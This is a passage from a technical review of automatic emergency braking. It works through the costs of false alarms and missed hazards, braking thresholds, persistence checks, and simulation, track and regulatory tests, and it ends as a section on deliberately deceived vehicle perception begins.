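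| Lead car's needless braking | Follower's braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² to a stop | 8 m/s² | Collision at 12 m/s |
| 8 m/s² for 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | Smallest gap 13 m |
| 3 m/s² for 2 s | 4 m/s² | Smallest gap 12.5 m |
| 3 m/s² to a stop | 4 m/s² | Smallest gap 6.5 m |

Braking causes a crash here only when it is both hard and prolonged, since gentle braking leaves room even if it lasts. How hard a car brakes for a given false alarm also depends on its design. When *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested five designs with the same kind of incorrect prediction, two braked at 8 m/s² and the other three at 0.6 m/s² or less.

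When both cars brake equally hard to a stop, the follower avoids a collision only if its headway is longer than its reaction time. A gap of 20 m at 20 m/s gives a headway of one second, which is too short for a driver who needs 1.5 s to react. With a 40 m gap, the same driver would stop 10 m behind the car in front.

Reaction times vary widely between drivers, and the assumed value can determine whether a calculation predicts a collision. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, assume 2.5 s for an unaided driver and 0.75 s for one whose car gives an alert. In the hard-braking example, the alerted driver stops 5 m short of the lead car, while the unaided driver hits it at 17.9 m/s before braking.

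Lucas-Estañ and colleagues also model the cars further back. A driver who cannot see past the car in front starts to react only when that car brakes, so the delays add up along the line. With unaided drivers, the second follower begins braking 5 s after the lead car. That delay is probably too long, since drivers can often see brake lights two cars ahead, but counting only the nearest follower still understates the harm of a sudden stop.

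Lucas-Estañ and colleagues class impacts of up to 15 m/s as low severity, but the collision at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) is severe under the 30 km/h rule of Oboril and colleagues.

Oboril and colleagues leave false alarms out of their motorway study because they calculate that, at 130 km/h with the lead car braking at 8 m/s², a one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the follower were less than 20 m behind. One second of such braking slows the car by only 29 km/h, so the result is plausible for brief false alarms in that traffic. It does not justify leaving out false alarms that last several seconds.

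A calculation that compares only where the two cars would stop can also miss a collision. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies a special case of the RSS following-distance rule in which this happens, when the rear car is faster than the front car at the end of its response time and can brake harder. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 5 m apart. The lead car brakes at 3 m/s², and the follower reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s². The calculation puts the follower's stopping point 17 m behind the lead car's, but the cars collide before either stops, at a relative speed of about 2 m/s.

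### The probability at which braking pays

The two harms can now go into one rule. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm that justified braking prevents, and F the harm that needless braking adds. Braking prevents an expected harm of pM and adds an expected harm of (1 − p)F. It pays when the first is larger:

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives the same threshold for collision alarms in general. If justified braking prevents 99 times as much harm as needless braking adds, the car should brake at any probability above 1 percent. If a close follower makes needless braking ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 109, or about 9 percent. A car that ignores the traffic behind it will use the wrong threshold some of the time. *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous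 Emergency Braking* (2021) describes one design that takes the vehicle behind into account.

A wrong choice costs more the further the true probability lies from the threshold:

extra expected harm = |p − threshold| × (F + M)

Motro and colleagues use this relation to put an upper limit on the extra harm an inaccurate estimate can cause. If the estimate is never wrong by more than two percentage points, the extra harm is at most 2 percent of F + M. When M = 99F, that limit is still 2F, the harm of two needless brakings.

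Low thresholds also require precise estimates. One common method simulates many random futures and counts how many end in a collision. Suppose the true probability is 2 percent, the threshold is 1 percent and the software simulates 100 futures. It brakes only if at least two contain a collision, but about 40 percent of the time, fewer than two will by chance. With 10,000 futures, that failure practically disappears, but the computer must do a hundred times as much work between scans.

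F and M are themselves estimates. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed risks for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. For wrong behaviour that can occur at any moment, they calculate:

injury rate = share of time in the situation × rate of the behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

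Suppose a car brakes hard for no reason once in 1,000 hours and has another vehicle close behind it 10 percent of the time. If a fifth of the needless brakings with a vehicle close behind end in a collision, and a tenth of those collisions injure someone, the car causes two injuries per million hours. That rate would exceed the 0.9 injuries per million hours that Werling and colleagues use as an invented benchmark for human drivers in traffic jams.

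They treat a missed hazard slightly differently, multiplying how often the hazard occurs (another car suddenly cutting in, for example) by the chance that the system fails to react. The calculations therefore need a count of hazards for misses and hours of exposure for needless braking.

A scoring rule can set F implicitly. In the simulation Hiratsuka and colleagues used, collisions from behind did not count as the car's fault, and a car earned the full progress score once it had covered 80 percent of the recorded distance. Both rules made F close to zero, so the best threshold was also close to zero.

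The threshold compares braking now with not braking at all, but a car can also wait for the next scan. Waiting does not reduce M until the deadline for full braking, and in that time the pedestrian may stop or the phantom may vanish. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) explains that it blocks the brake until TTC falls below a limit such as 2 s because the earlier the brake acts, the more likely it is that the situation would have changed by itself.

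After the deadline, M shrinks because the brakes can remove less speed before impact. If harm is proportional to the energy of the impact, braking after 2 s in the 45 m example prevents only a fifth as much harm as braking after 1 s. A threshold of 1 percent at 1 s therefore rises to nearly 5 percent at 2 s.

### Why most braking can be needless

Real hazards are rare compared with how often software checks for them, so even a small false alarm rate causes many needless brakings. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 10 of which involve a real hazard. If it detects 99 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.01 percent of the other cases, it will detect about 10 real hazards and raise about 100 false alarms.

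| | Vehicle brakes | Vehicle does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real hazards | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 999,990 harmless cases | 100 | 999,890 |

Of the roughly 110 brakings, 100 are needless, or about 91 percent. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that a driver warning can have a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate and still be wrong most of the time, because collisions are so uncommon. This system brakes needlessly ten times for every necessary braking, a worse ratio than psychologists tend to test. In the low-reliability condition of *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) gave drivers three false alarms for every true one.

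Catching more hazards would barely reduce the share of needless brakings, which would still be 91 percent if the system caught all 10. For only half of its brakings to be needless, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.001 percent.

A high share of needless braking does not prove that the threshold is wrong. With M = 99F, the 9.9 justified brakings prevent 980F of harm and the 100 needless ones add 100F, so the system does far more good than harm. If every car had a close follower and each needless braking did ten times as much harm, the needless brakings would add 1,000F and the system would do slightly more harm than good.

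At ten decisions a second, a million decisions take 28 hours, so a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent means between three and four needless brakings per hour. A false alarm percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) converts percentages to hourly rates for a system that uses sound to detect hazards the camera cannot see. Targets of 1, 2 and 5 percent false alarms per time window produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour. These hourly figures are rough because they come from about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so a single alarm adds nearly ten to the hourly rate.

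The same alarm can have different false alarm rates depending on the unit counted. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), an alarm that predicts when drivers will take over from the assistance system had a false alarm rate of 5.3 percent when counted by short intervals and 10.0 percent when counted by the longer windows that contain them.

Needless braking is so rare that measuring its rate directly takes a very long time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore splits this rate into the rate of false collision predictions and the chance that the braking logic acts on one. If a car makes one false prediction every 10 hours and brakes for one in 1,000 of them, it brakes needlessly once every 10,000 hours. Engineers can measure the rate of false predictions with far less driving. The chance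 that the car brakes for one depends on features such as the persistence check.

### What a persistence check costs

At 20 m/s and ten scans a second, the car travels 2 m during each extra scan that a persistence check requires. If the car first detects the obstacle well before the deadline, it can still stop in time. If it first detects the obstacle at the deadline, a three-scan check delays braking by 0.2 s, and the car hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 20 × 0.2) = 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

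That assumes the sensors see the obstacle in every scan. If a missed scan resets the count, an obstacle that the sensors detect 90 percent of the time needs 3.7 scans on average to pass a three-scan check, instead of 1.1 for a first detection, and the car travels about 5 m farther before braking. An obstacle that they detect only half the time needs 14 scans on average instead of 2, which adds 24 m, almost the whole stopping distance. The check therefore delays braking most for the hazards that are hardest to see. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* makes this tradeoff, keeping false alarms low but missing some crossing pedestrians, because its brake is only a last resort.

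The benefit of the three-scan check depends on whether errors in successive scans are independent. Suppose 1 percent of scans contain a phantom. Without the check, that is 360 false scans an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a phantom passes the check about once every 28 hours.

Now suppose that 1 percent of scans still contain a phantom, but each phantom has a 90 percent chance of reappearing in the next scan. The 360 false scans then come from about 36 phantoms an hour, each lasting ten scans on average. Of these, 81 percent, or about 29 an hour, last for at least three scans and pass the check. The check now removes only about a fifth of the phantoms, compared with nearly all of them in the previous case, even though the per-scan error rate is the same.

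Real errors often repeat because their cause is still there in the next scan. *The missing link* (2021) describes how rain or snow can make a system misplace an oncoming vehicle several times in a row, so that it calculates the wrong speed for the vehicle and may turn left in front of it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* found another long-lasting phantom, which stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The speed loss it called for totaled 7.2 m/s, about twice the 3.5 m/s that the paper gives as Euro NCAP's criterion for a false activation.

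Ranking detection systems by how many phantom cars they produce can therefore put them in the wrong order. In the same analysis, one system produced fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and the speed loss they required was 50% larger.

Filters can remove many errors. *LSRE* (2025) filtered its risk signal over time and reduced false alarms from 8.29 to 0.98 percent of frames in 30 minutes of simulated ordinary driving.

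How long an error lasts also matters for missed hazards. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied how often a simulated car detected the vehicle it was following. Above a detection rate of about 75 percent, detecting the vehicle more often did not prevent more collisions. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect.

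Counting missed detections differently can change a safety estimate almost sixfold, as figures from Oboril and colleagues show. They ran a simple lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three severe misses that together lasted 17 frames. They counted each frame as a separate miss, assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary, and estimated one severe crash every 0.4 hours. Counting three misses instead would give one every 2.3 hours. Neither estimate describes a real automated car, which would have several kinds of sensor.

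Comparing sensors with each other doesn't make the car travel farther before it brakes. Werling and colleagues describe a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if any two detect a pedestrian. One faulty sensor therefore can't trigger the brakes or prevent braking on its own. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one sensor misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. If their errors are independent, the combined system misses about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. But if fog blinded two sensors at once in just one encounter in 1,000, the system would miss about 90 times as many.

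### Mobileye's case for braking early and gently

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes late and hard, so each false alarm is dangerous and designers must keep false alarms extremely rare. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) argues that AEB misses hazards as a result, and that manufacturers also have to switch it off at high speeds, where needless braking is most dangerous. The paper proposes a Mobileye system called Automatic Preventive Braking, which starts to brake as soon as the gap to the car ahead falls below a safe distance and limits jerk so that deceleration builds up gradually. A false alarm would then neither jolt the driver nor surprise the driver behind. Designers could accept more false alarms so that the system misses fewer hazards, and could leave it on at motorway speeds.

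Gentle braking lowers the threshold by reducing F. If M is 99 times F, cutting F to a tenth while M stays the same lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.1 percent. Suppose gentle braking builds up at 2 m/s³ to a maximum of 4 m/s². A phantom that vanishes after one second then slows the car by 1 m/s, compared with 8 m/s under full braking. Even if the phantom persists and the car stops, the follower in the earlier example (20 m behind, reacting after 1.5 s and braking at 4 m/s²) stops 9 m behind it.

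M stays the same only if the car starts braking early enough. With this gentle profile, the car needs 69 m instead of 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it has to decide 2.2 s sooner. Many apparent hazards would have resolved themselves in that time. Early braking therefore makes each false alarm less harmful but also makes false alarms more common, and we can't tell from this argument which effect is larger.

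The answer depends largely on how many hazards current systems miss. Suppose designers use the lower F to accept ten times as many false alarms, which keeps the total harm from needless braking at 100F per million decisions, measured in the original F. Improving detection from 99 to 99.9 percent then gains only 9F, while improving it from 60 to 99 percent gains 386F. In both cases the car would brake gently but needlessly about 36 times an hour, which few drivers would tolerate.

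Braking gently before braking fully avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking at 3 m/s² when it is 40 m from an apparent obstacle, and can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. It can wait 1.33 s before braking fully, by which time it has slowed to 16 m/s and is 16 m from the obstacle. If it hadn't braked gently first, it would have had to brake fully after 0.75 s. The extra time gives the software nearly six more scans to determine whether the obstacle is real, and if it isn't, the car has slowed by only 4 m/s.

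*Vision Zero* includes a proof that a car with this system will not hit the one ahead if it starts at a safe distance and the car ahead does not brake harder than a set limit. The proof does not cover being hit from behind by a driver who may have no such system. Under RSS, the model on which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based the proposal, that driver should have left enough room for sudden braking. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked recorded traffic against a safe-distance rule and found that just over half of drivers kept to it strictly. Most of the others came close, and severe violations were rare.

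Gentle braking reduces much of this risk, but the driver behind still has to notice that braking gently in return may not be enough. A driver 20 m back who takes 2.5 s to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² hits the stopping car at 6 m/s. If the same driver brakes at 8 m/s², the gap never falls below 10 m.

*Vision Zero* estimates that the system would eliminate about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes. That figure comes from assuming that sensing and equipment fail in no more than one dangerous situation in 100, not from measurement. It also depends on drivers leaving the system on, although the design lets them turn it off.

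Traffic flow is the harder test, since the full title of *Vision Zero* asks whether accidents can be eliminated "without compromising traffic throughput". The number of cars a lane carries is speed multiplied by density (*Communication and Computing Resource Optimization for Connected Autonomous Driving*, 2020), so at a given speed, longer gaps mean fewer cars. The formula in *Vision Zero* gives a longer safe distance when the rear car brakes more gently, because it needs more room to stop. In the following table, the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², both cars travel at 20 m/s and each car is 4.5 m long.

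| Build-up of braking | Maximum braking | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s³ | 4 m/s² | 44 m | about 1,470 |
| 10 m/s³ | 6 m/s² | 14 m | about 3,840 |

Drivers who keep a 20 m gap fill a lane with about 2,940 cars an hour. The gentle setting would halve that number and would brake for drivers who consider their following distance normal. The firmer setting interferes with almost nobody but gives the car behind less time to respond. Both gaps leave out sensor delay, and half a second of it would add 10 m. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a defence of RSS, acknowledges that very cautious assumptions about other drivers would be safe but would slow traffic and annoy people, so the choice of parameters has to balance safety against usefulness.

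Even a gentle slowdown can grow as it passes from car to car. In the example, the lead car braked at 3 m/s² and the follower at 4 m/s². If every driver brakes a third harder than the one in front, the third follower brakes at 7 m/s². *Integrated Framework of Vehicle Dynamics, Instabilities, Energy Models* (2021) describes how small disturbances in steady traffic can grow into large slowdowns that travel backwards along the road. Frequent false alarms would cause such disturbances. In the car-following model of *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025), however, a line of cars became more stable when drivers wanted a longer headway, so the 44 m gap that halves a lane's capacity would also make stop-and-go waves less likely.

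## Tests of emergency braking in simulation and on the track

To choose a braking threshold, engineers need to know how often a system misses real hazards and how often it brakes when there is no hazard. They can run hundreds of thousands of encounters in simulation, but the sensors and road users are simulated too. A test track has real cars, sensors and brakes, but allows far fewer runs. In most of these tests nobody tries to deceive the system, so the results show how well it copes with ordinary difficulties such as noise, poor geometry and people who step out late.

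### A last-resort brake in 400,000 simulated encounters

A team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich simulated 400,000 encounters to test the separate emergency brake described in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*. This brake can act on where an object is in the strip of road the car is about to cover, how urgent the situation is, or a mixture of the two.

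Position alone is enough if the software is not yet tracking the object and the object lies within the distance the car needs to stop:

braking zone = speed × system delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + buffer

Once the software is tracking the object, it instead predicts whether the object will still be in the strip when the car arrives, and brakes if the car is about to need its full braking force. If neither test is conclusive, it combines a position score G and an urgency score T, each between 0 and 1:

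combined score = 1 − (1 − G)(1 − T)

The car brakes when the combined score reaches 0.89 in two consecutive scans, provided the object is likely to be in the way when the car gets there. Scores of 0.6 and 0.7 combine to 0.88, which is just too low, while two scores of 0.7 combine to 0.91. Two moderate scores can therefore trigger braking together when neither would alone.

In half of the trials, a vehicle ahead braked to a stop, and in the other half, a pedestrian-sized target crossed at 0.5 to 3 m/s. The car travelled at 3 to 30 km/h, and the simulation added random errors to the distances and speeds that the brake received. The team also ran each encounter without braking, to see whether a collision would follow, and with braking as early as possible, to see whether braking could have prevented it.

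| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Target crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Unavoidable collisions | 59,690 | 93,840 |
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Avoidable collisions with no brake command | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Harmless trials | 18 | 71,497 |
| Harmless trials with braking | 4 (22%) | 799 (1.12%) |

In all 75 misses behind another vehicle, the car approached a stopped vehicle so slowly that neither measure of urgency reached its threshold before contact.

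Crossing traffic is harder. A vehicle ahead is in the strip from the start, and the simulation assumed that the software was already tracking it. The software detects a crossing target only when it touches the edge of the strip, and has no estimate of its speed for the first two scans. A crossing target may also leave the strip before the car arrives. A person 0.4 m wide who walks at 1.5 m/s clears a strip 2 m wide in 1.6 seconds, so the software has to predict when she will be in the strip to within a fraction of a second to determine whether she will be hit. A narrow target that the software is already tracking counts as urgent only when it is very close.

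The brake acted in 75.8 percent of avoidable crossing collisions, but this figure counts brake commands, and not all of these collisions were prevented. On average the command came 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the target. At 16.5 km/h, the middle of the tested range, the car is then 1.6 m away. The simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and about 0.15 seconds more to build up force, so the car would still be moving at about 14 km/h at contact. Some commands came earlier than average, but many of them probably softened the impact without preventing it.

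However, ideal braking is a harsh standard for the Munich brake. The ideal brake acts on the first scan in which the target touches the strip, so it would also stop the car for many people who were about to walk clear. The Munich brake does not act this early because it is only a last resort.

The 4 false brakings in 18 harmless trials are weak evidence of how often the car brakes needlessly behind other vehicles. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere between about 6 and 48 percent. The trials are also an odd sample, because in the run without braking the car holds its speed while the vehicle ahead always stops, so the car must eventually hit it. Given the ranges of speed and distance that the team used, the car avoids a collision only if it travels at about 4 km/h or less, so that the 60-second trial ends before it arrives. The four "false" brakings may have come shortly before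 a collision that the simulation did not run long enough to record.

The 1.12 percent for crossing targets is much more precise, since it comes from 71,497 trials. But in every trial the car and the target were due to reach the same point within three seconds of each other. Most pedestrians a car passes do not come nearly that close, so the figure cannot be converted into false alarms per hour of driving.

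The team also compared shapes for the monitored strip by placing a cylinder at the outer edge of the car's path, mostly on bends. A simple parallelogram covered the cylinder in every trial, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1 percent of them. A strip traced from the car's two rear corners never covered the cylinder in 57.7 percent of trials. With the full strip, which follows all four corners, the car detected the cylinder every time and had no collisions. Every trial contained a hazard, so this experiment cannot show how often the full strip would make the car brake for a post or a parked car just outside its path.

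### One brake at several settings

Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned their camera-based brake on recordings from AlpaSim, a simulated driving challenge. Their first version would have reacted in time, at least a second before impact, in 38 of 41 frontal collisions. It would also have braked in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing went wrong.

Cars parked at the kerb were the main cause of false danger signals. The detector draws a rectangle around each car in the image, and the software projects the rectangle's bottom edge onto a flat road to locate the car. When a car is seen at an angle, the corners of the rectangle stick out beyond its wheels. A corner could then land in the path of the moving car, even though the detector had correctly recognised the parked car.

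Besides narrowing the strip, Hiratsuka and colleagues used only the middle part of each bottom edge and required stronger evidence before braking. The table shows some of the settings they compared. The strip width is the distance on each side of the planned path, and the trigger is the required deceleration at which the brake acts.

| Strip | Part of bottom edge used | Trigger | Braked in time | Braked in clean runs |
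|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | All | 2 m/s² | 38 of 41 | 29 of 46 |
| 1.6 m | All | 3 m/s² | 36 of 41 | 38 of 62 |
| 1.45 m | Middle 70% | 3 m/s² | 34 of 41 | 24 of 62 |
| 1.3 m | Middle 70% | 3 m/s² | 32 of 41 | 22 of 62 |
| 1.3 m (chosen) | Middle 40% | 3 m/s² | 29 of 41 | 19 of 62 |
| 1.3 m | Middle 40% | 4 m/s², smaller stopping gap | 24 of 41 | 15 of 62 |

Even the strictest setting braked needlessly in about a quarter of the clean runs, and it reacted in time to fewer than 60 percent of the collisions. A run in one of the team's timing tests lasted about 27 seconds. If that is typical, 62 runs make up 28 minutes of driving, and the chosen setting would brake needlessly about once every minute and a half, which is too often for a production car.

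The narrower strip also contributed to collisions in the simulator. In the first set of runs with the brake active, the car still caused 12 collisions. Six involved obstacles about 2 m to one side, which entered the strip too late or never entered it. In two others, the estimated distance stopped changing at close range, perhaps because the car's own bonnet hid the other vehicle's wheels.

The brake was still worth using in the challenge because the scoring rule did not treat being struck from behind as the car's fault. A car that caused a collision scored zero, but one struck from behind only stopped earning progress and kept what it had already earned. In the first set of runs with the brake, the 25 cars struck from behind scored about 0.68 out of 1 on average. Of the 35 scenes in which the car caused a collision without the brake, 11 became scenes in which another vehicle struck it from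 behind, and the score rose in all 11.

Across both sets of runs, the brake raised the average score by 0.08. A rough estimate from the published scores puts the gain at only about 0.035 if every run in which the car was struck from behind had scored zero, with almost no gain in the second set. A zero is too harsh for a collision that the following driver might have avoided, but the estimate shows that the brake's apparent benefit depends heavily on how the scoring assigns blame for rear-end collisions.

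### Learning from other people's crashes

A risk predictor can also raise false alarms because of the examples used to train it, such as crashes that do not involve the filming car. Goldshmidt and colleagues, who work for the dashcam company Nexar, reviewed three older video collections and found that 40 to 92 percent of the crashes they kept did not involve the filming car.

Several predictors were compared on 1,344 Nexar videos. In half of them the filming car crashed or had to make an emergency manoeuvre, and in the other half it drove normally. DSTA and UString are earlier research networks. The warning system uses fixed distance rules, and the two BADAS networks were trained only on events involving the filming car. The separation score is the chance that a predictor rates a random dangerous video as riskier than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

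| Predictor | Separation score | Average alert before the event |
|---|---|---|
| UString | 0.48 | 9.1 s |
| DSTA | 0.54 | 9.8 s |
| Rule-based warning | 0.64 | 8.7 s |
| BADAS-Open (1,500 training videos) | 0.88 | 4.9 s |
| BADAS1.0 (40,000 training videos) | 0.91 | 3.9 s |

The two earlier networks did no better than guessing at which drivers were in danger. Their early alerts are also a bad sign, because an alert nine seconds before a crash probably responds to ordinary traffic and precedes the crash only by coincidence. At 50 km/h a car covers 125 m in that time, and the trained drivers who watched such videos typically reacted less than two seconds before impact. The test counts such an alert as a success, but on the road it would be a false danger signal.

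These results fit the explanation that training on irrelevant crashes makes a network raise false alarms, but they do not isolate that cause. BADAS also uses a newer kind of network, and Goldshmidt and colleagues did not train the same network on both kinds of crash. The rule-based system was not trained on any crashes and still performed poorly, which the team attributes to false alarms in dense traffic. Results on the older collections are even weaker evidence. One collection contains only 13 usable crashes involving the filming car. Another has 327 dangerous videos and only 40 harmless ones, which the team took from the calm opening seconds of crash videos.

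BADAS raises many false alarms too. When its training labels marked the last 1.5 seconds before a crash as dangerous, it caught 93.9 percent of dangerous videos, and 78.5 percent of its alarms were correct. If half of the videos were harmless, as in the main test, it raised an alarm in about 26 percent of the harmless ones. Labelling the last 2 seconds as dangerous raised detection to 96.4 percent but raised that false alarm rate to about 34 percent. In normal traffic, where nearly every moment is harmless, a far larger share of the alarms would be false. The openly released version also missed more events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than events involving cars, and it did worst with animals.

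### Turning vehicles on the test track

Tests with real cars use real sensors instead of simulated ones. AAA, the US motoring organisation, tested four cars from the 2026 model year with automatic emergency braking designed for intersections. According to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026), all four avoided a collision in standardized left-turn tests, but three crashed when an oncoming vehicle turned into their path.

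AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) tested AEB on cars that met crossing traffic or turned left in front of an oncoming vehicle, and every run ended in a crash, according to F&I Magazine's *Crash tests show automatic braking needs tweaks*. Such collisions accounted for 39.2 percent of deaths in the two-car crashes from 2016 to 2020 that AAA examined. AAA excluded crashes in which the striking car had already skidded or left the road.

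AEB has improved more in the simpler case of a vehicle straight ahead. In AAA's *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), 2024 models avoided every forward collision at speeds up to 35 mph (56 km/h), while 2017 and 2018 models avoided 51 percent.

An oncoming vehicle that turns is difficult because it looks harmless until it starts to turn. If the software extends the vehicle's current motion in a straight line, it predicts that the two cars will pass in separate lanes. A test car travelling at 40 km/h needs 7.7 m to stop at 8 m/s², plus 3.3 m if its software takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the hazard. If the other vehicle begins its turn less than 11 m away, the car cannot stop before reaching that point, however good its sensors are. The software could brake earlier only by treating oncoming vehicles as likely to turn, but then the car would brake needlessly at many intersections.

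Four cars are too few to estimate how AEB performs across all new models, but the results show that a car can pass a standardized intersection test and fail a closely related one. A pass is therefore weak evidence of how a car will perform in situations outside the protocol.

### False alarms in the regulations

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, includes two tests without a hazard, in which the car drives over a steel plate or between parked vehicles. Both tests limit added braking to 0.25 g, which rules out an emergency stop but allows noticeable braking. A car that braked at 2.4 m/s² for the steel plate would pass, even if it slowed from 80 to 54 km/h in three seconds.

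The tests with hazards cover much more. The car has to avoid stopped, slower and braking vehicles, as well as pedestrians who cross, stand in or walk along its path, at a range of speeds. The standard also requires AEB to operate at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), where needless braking is much more dangerous than at 80 km/h, the speed of the steel-plate test. A manufacturer that makes its system more sensitive to pass the hazard tests therefore faces only limited testing for the false alarms this may cause.

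The standard is law, but manufacturers do not have to comply yet. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The extension is not final, although NHTSA's announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, and the original dates remain in effect unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

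NHTSA says it extended the deadline because, in preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). These facts are compatible with NHTSA's test results, since AEB can prevent many crashes and still fail a standard that requires cars to avoid contact at higher speeds and at night.

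UN Regulation No. 152 already governs the approval of AEB in cars and vans in the European Union and many other countries. Its track tests use stationary and slower vehicles, crossing pedestrians and, in later versions, crossing cyclists. Manufacturers must design the system to avoid braking when a driver would see no impending collision, and assessors check whether they have done so. Unlike the US standard, the regulation does not rely on a single limit such as 0.25 g to judge false alarms. Assessors can therefore consider more situations than the two US track tests cover, but the result depends more on their judgement and on the manufacturer's evidence.

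| Test | With a hazard | Without a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Munich brake, vehicle ahead | 199,982 trials | 18 trials |
| Munich brake, crossing target | 128,503 trials | 71,497 trials |
| Hiratsuka and colleagues, replay | 41 runs | 46 or 62 runs |
| Goldshmidt and colleagues, Nexar videos | 672 videos | 672 videos |
| FMVSS 127 | 6 basic situations | 2 situations |
| UN Regulation No. 152 | 4 basic situations | Assessment of the design |
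| AAA, 2026 | 2 reported situations | None in the headline results |

The units differ between rows, since one situation in a regulation may involve many runs at different speeds. Even so, the tests of real cars concentrate on hazards, which are rare in ordinary driving.

### What a clean run can show

A few runs are often enough to learn something useful about missed hazards. If a car stops for a dummy in 20 runs out of 20, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it would stop in at least 86 percent of such runs. A single collision with the dummy shows that the system can fail in a situation the manufacturer knew about in advance. Running the same test on different car models also allows a fair comparison.

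The same number of runs is nearly useless for false alarms, because an acceptable rate is so much lower. If the chance of needless braking in one run is q, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest value of q that would still produce a clean series 5 percent of the time is:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs in a row | False alarm rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | up to 78% |
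| 20 | up to 14% |
| 300 | up to 1% |
| 30,000 | up to 0.01% |

A car that wrongly brakes for half of all steel plates has a 50 percent chance of passing a single test run over one. From 30,000 clean runs, engineers would learn a great deal about that plate on that track but very little about how the car responds to bridges, shadows, tunnel entrances or cars parked on a bend, so tests need varied scenes as well as repeated runs.

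Simulation, by contrast, can give precise error rates, though only for the situations it models. The Munich team's false alarm rate for crossing targets is accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, but it applies to single targets crossing at constant speed in front of a simulated sensor. The simulation would not have revealed an error like the one Hiratsuka and colleagues found with parked cars, because it had no parked cars and gave the braking software each target's position directly.

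To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars brake needlessly less than once in 100,000 km, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 km of varied driving without a false alarm, which no test track can supply. In its proposal, NHTSA asked manufacturers and the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Most of that data will have to come from cars already on the road.

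## Experiments that deceive the vehicle on purpose

In the tests described so far, errors arose from noise, awkward geometry or poor training. An attacker can choose when an error happens and keep it going, which defeats safeguards that assume errors are brief and random. Researchers have deceived braking and cruise-control software in simulators and, in a few cases, in real cars. Their results show how much harm each kind of error can do at a bad moment, but not how often such errors occur in ordinary driving.

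### A car that vanishes and one that isn't there

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a simulation study from December 2025, compares both errors in the same car. The car had AEB, which acts when TTC falls below 1.2 seconds, and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a set gap to the car ahead. The study inserted the errors directly into the list of objects the car's software had detected, without reproducing the deception of the lidar itself.

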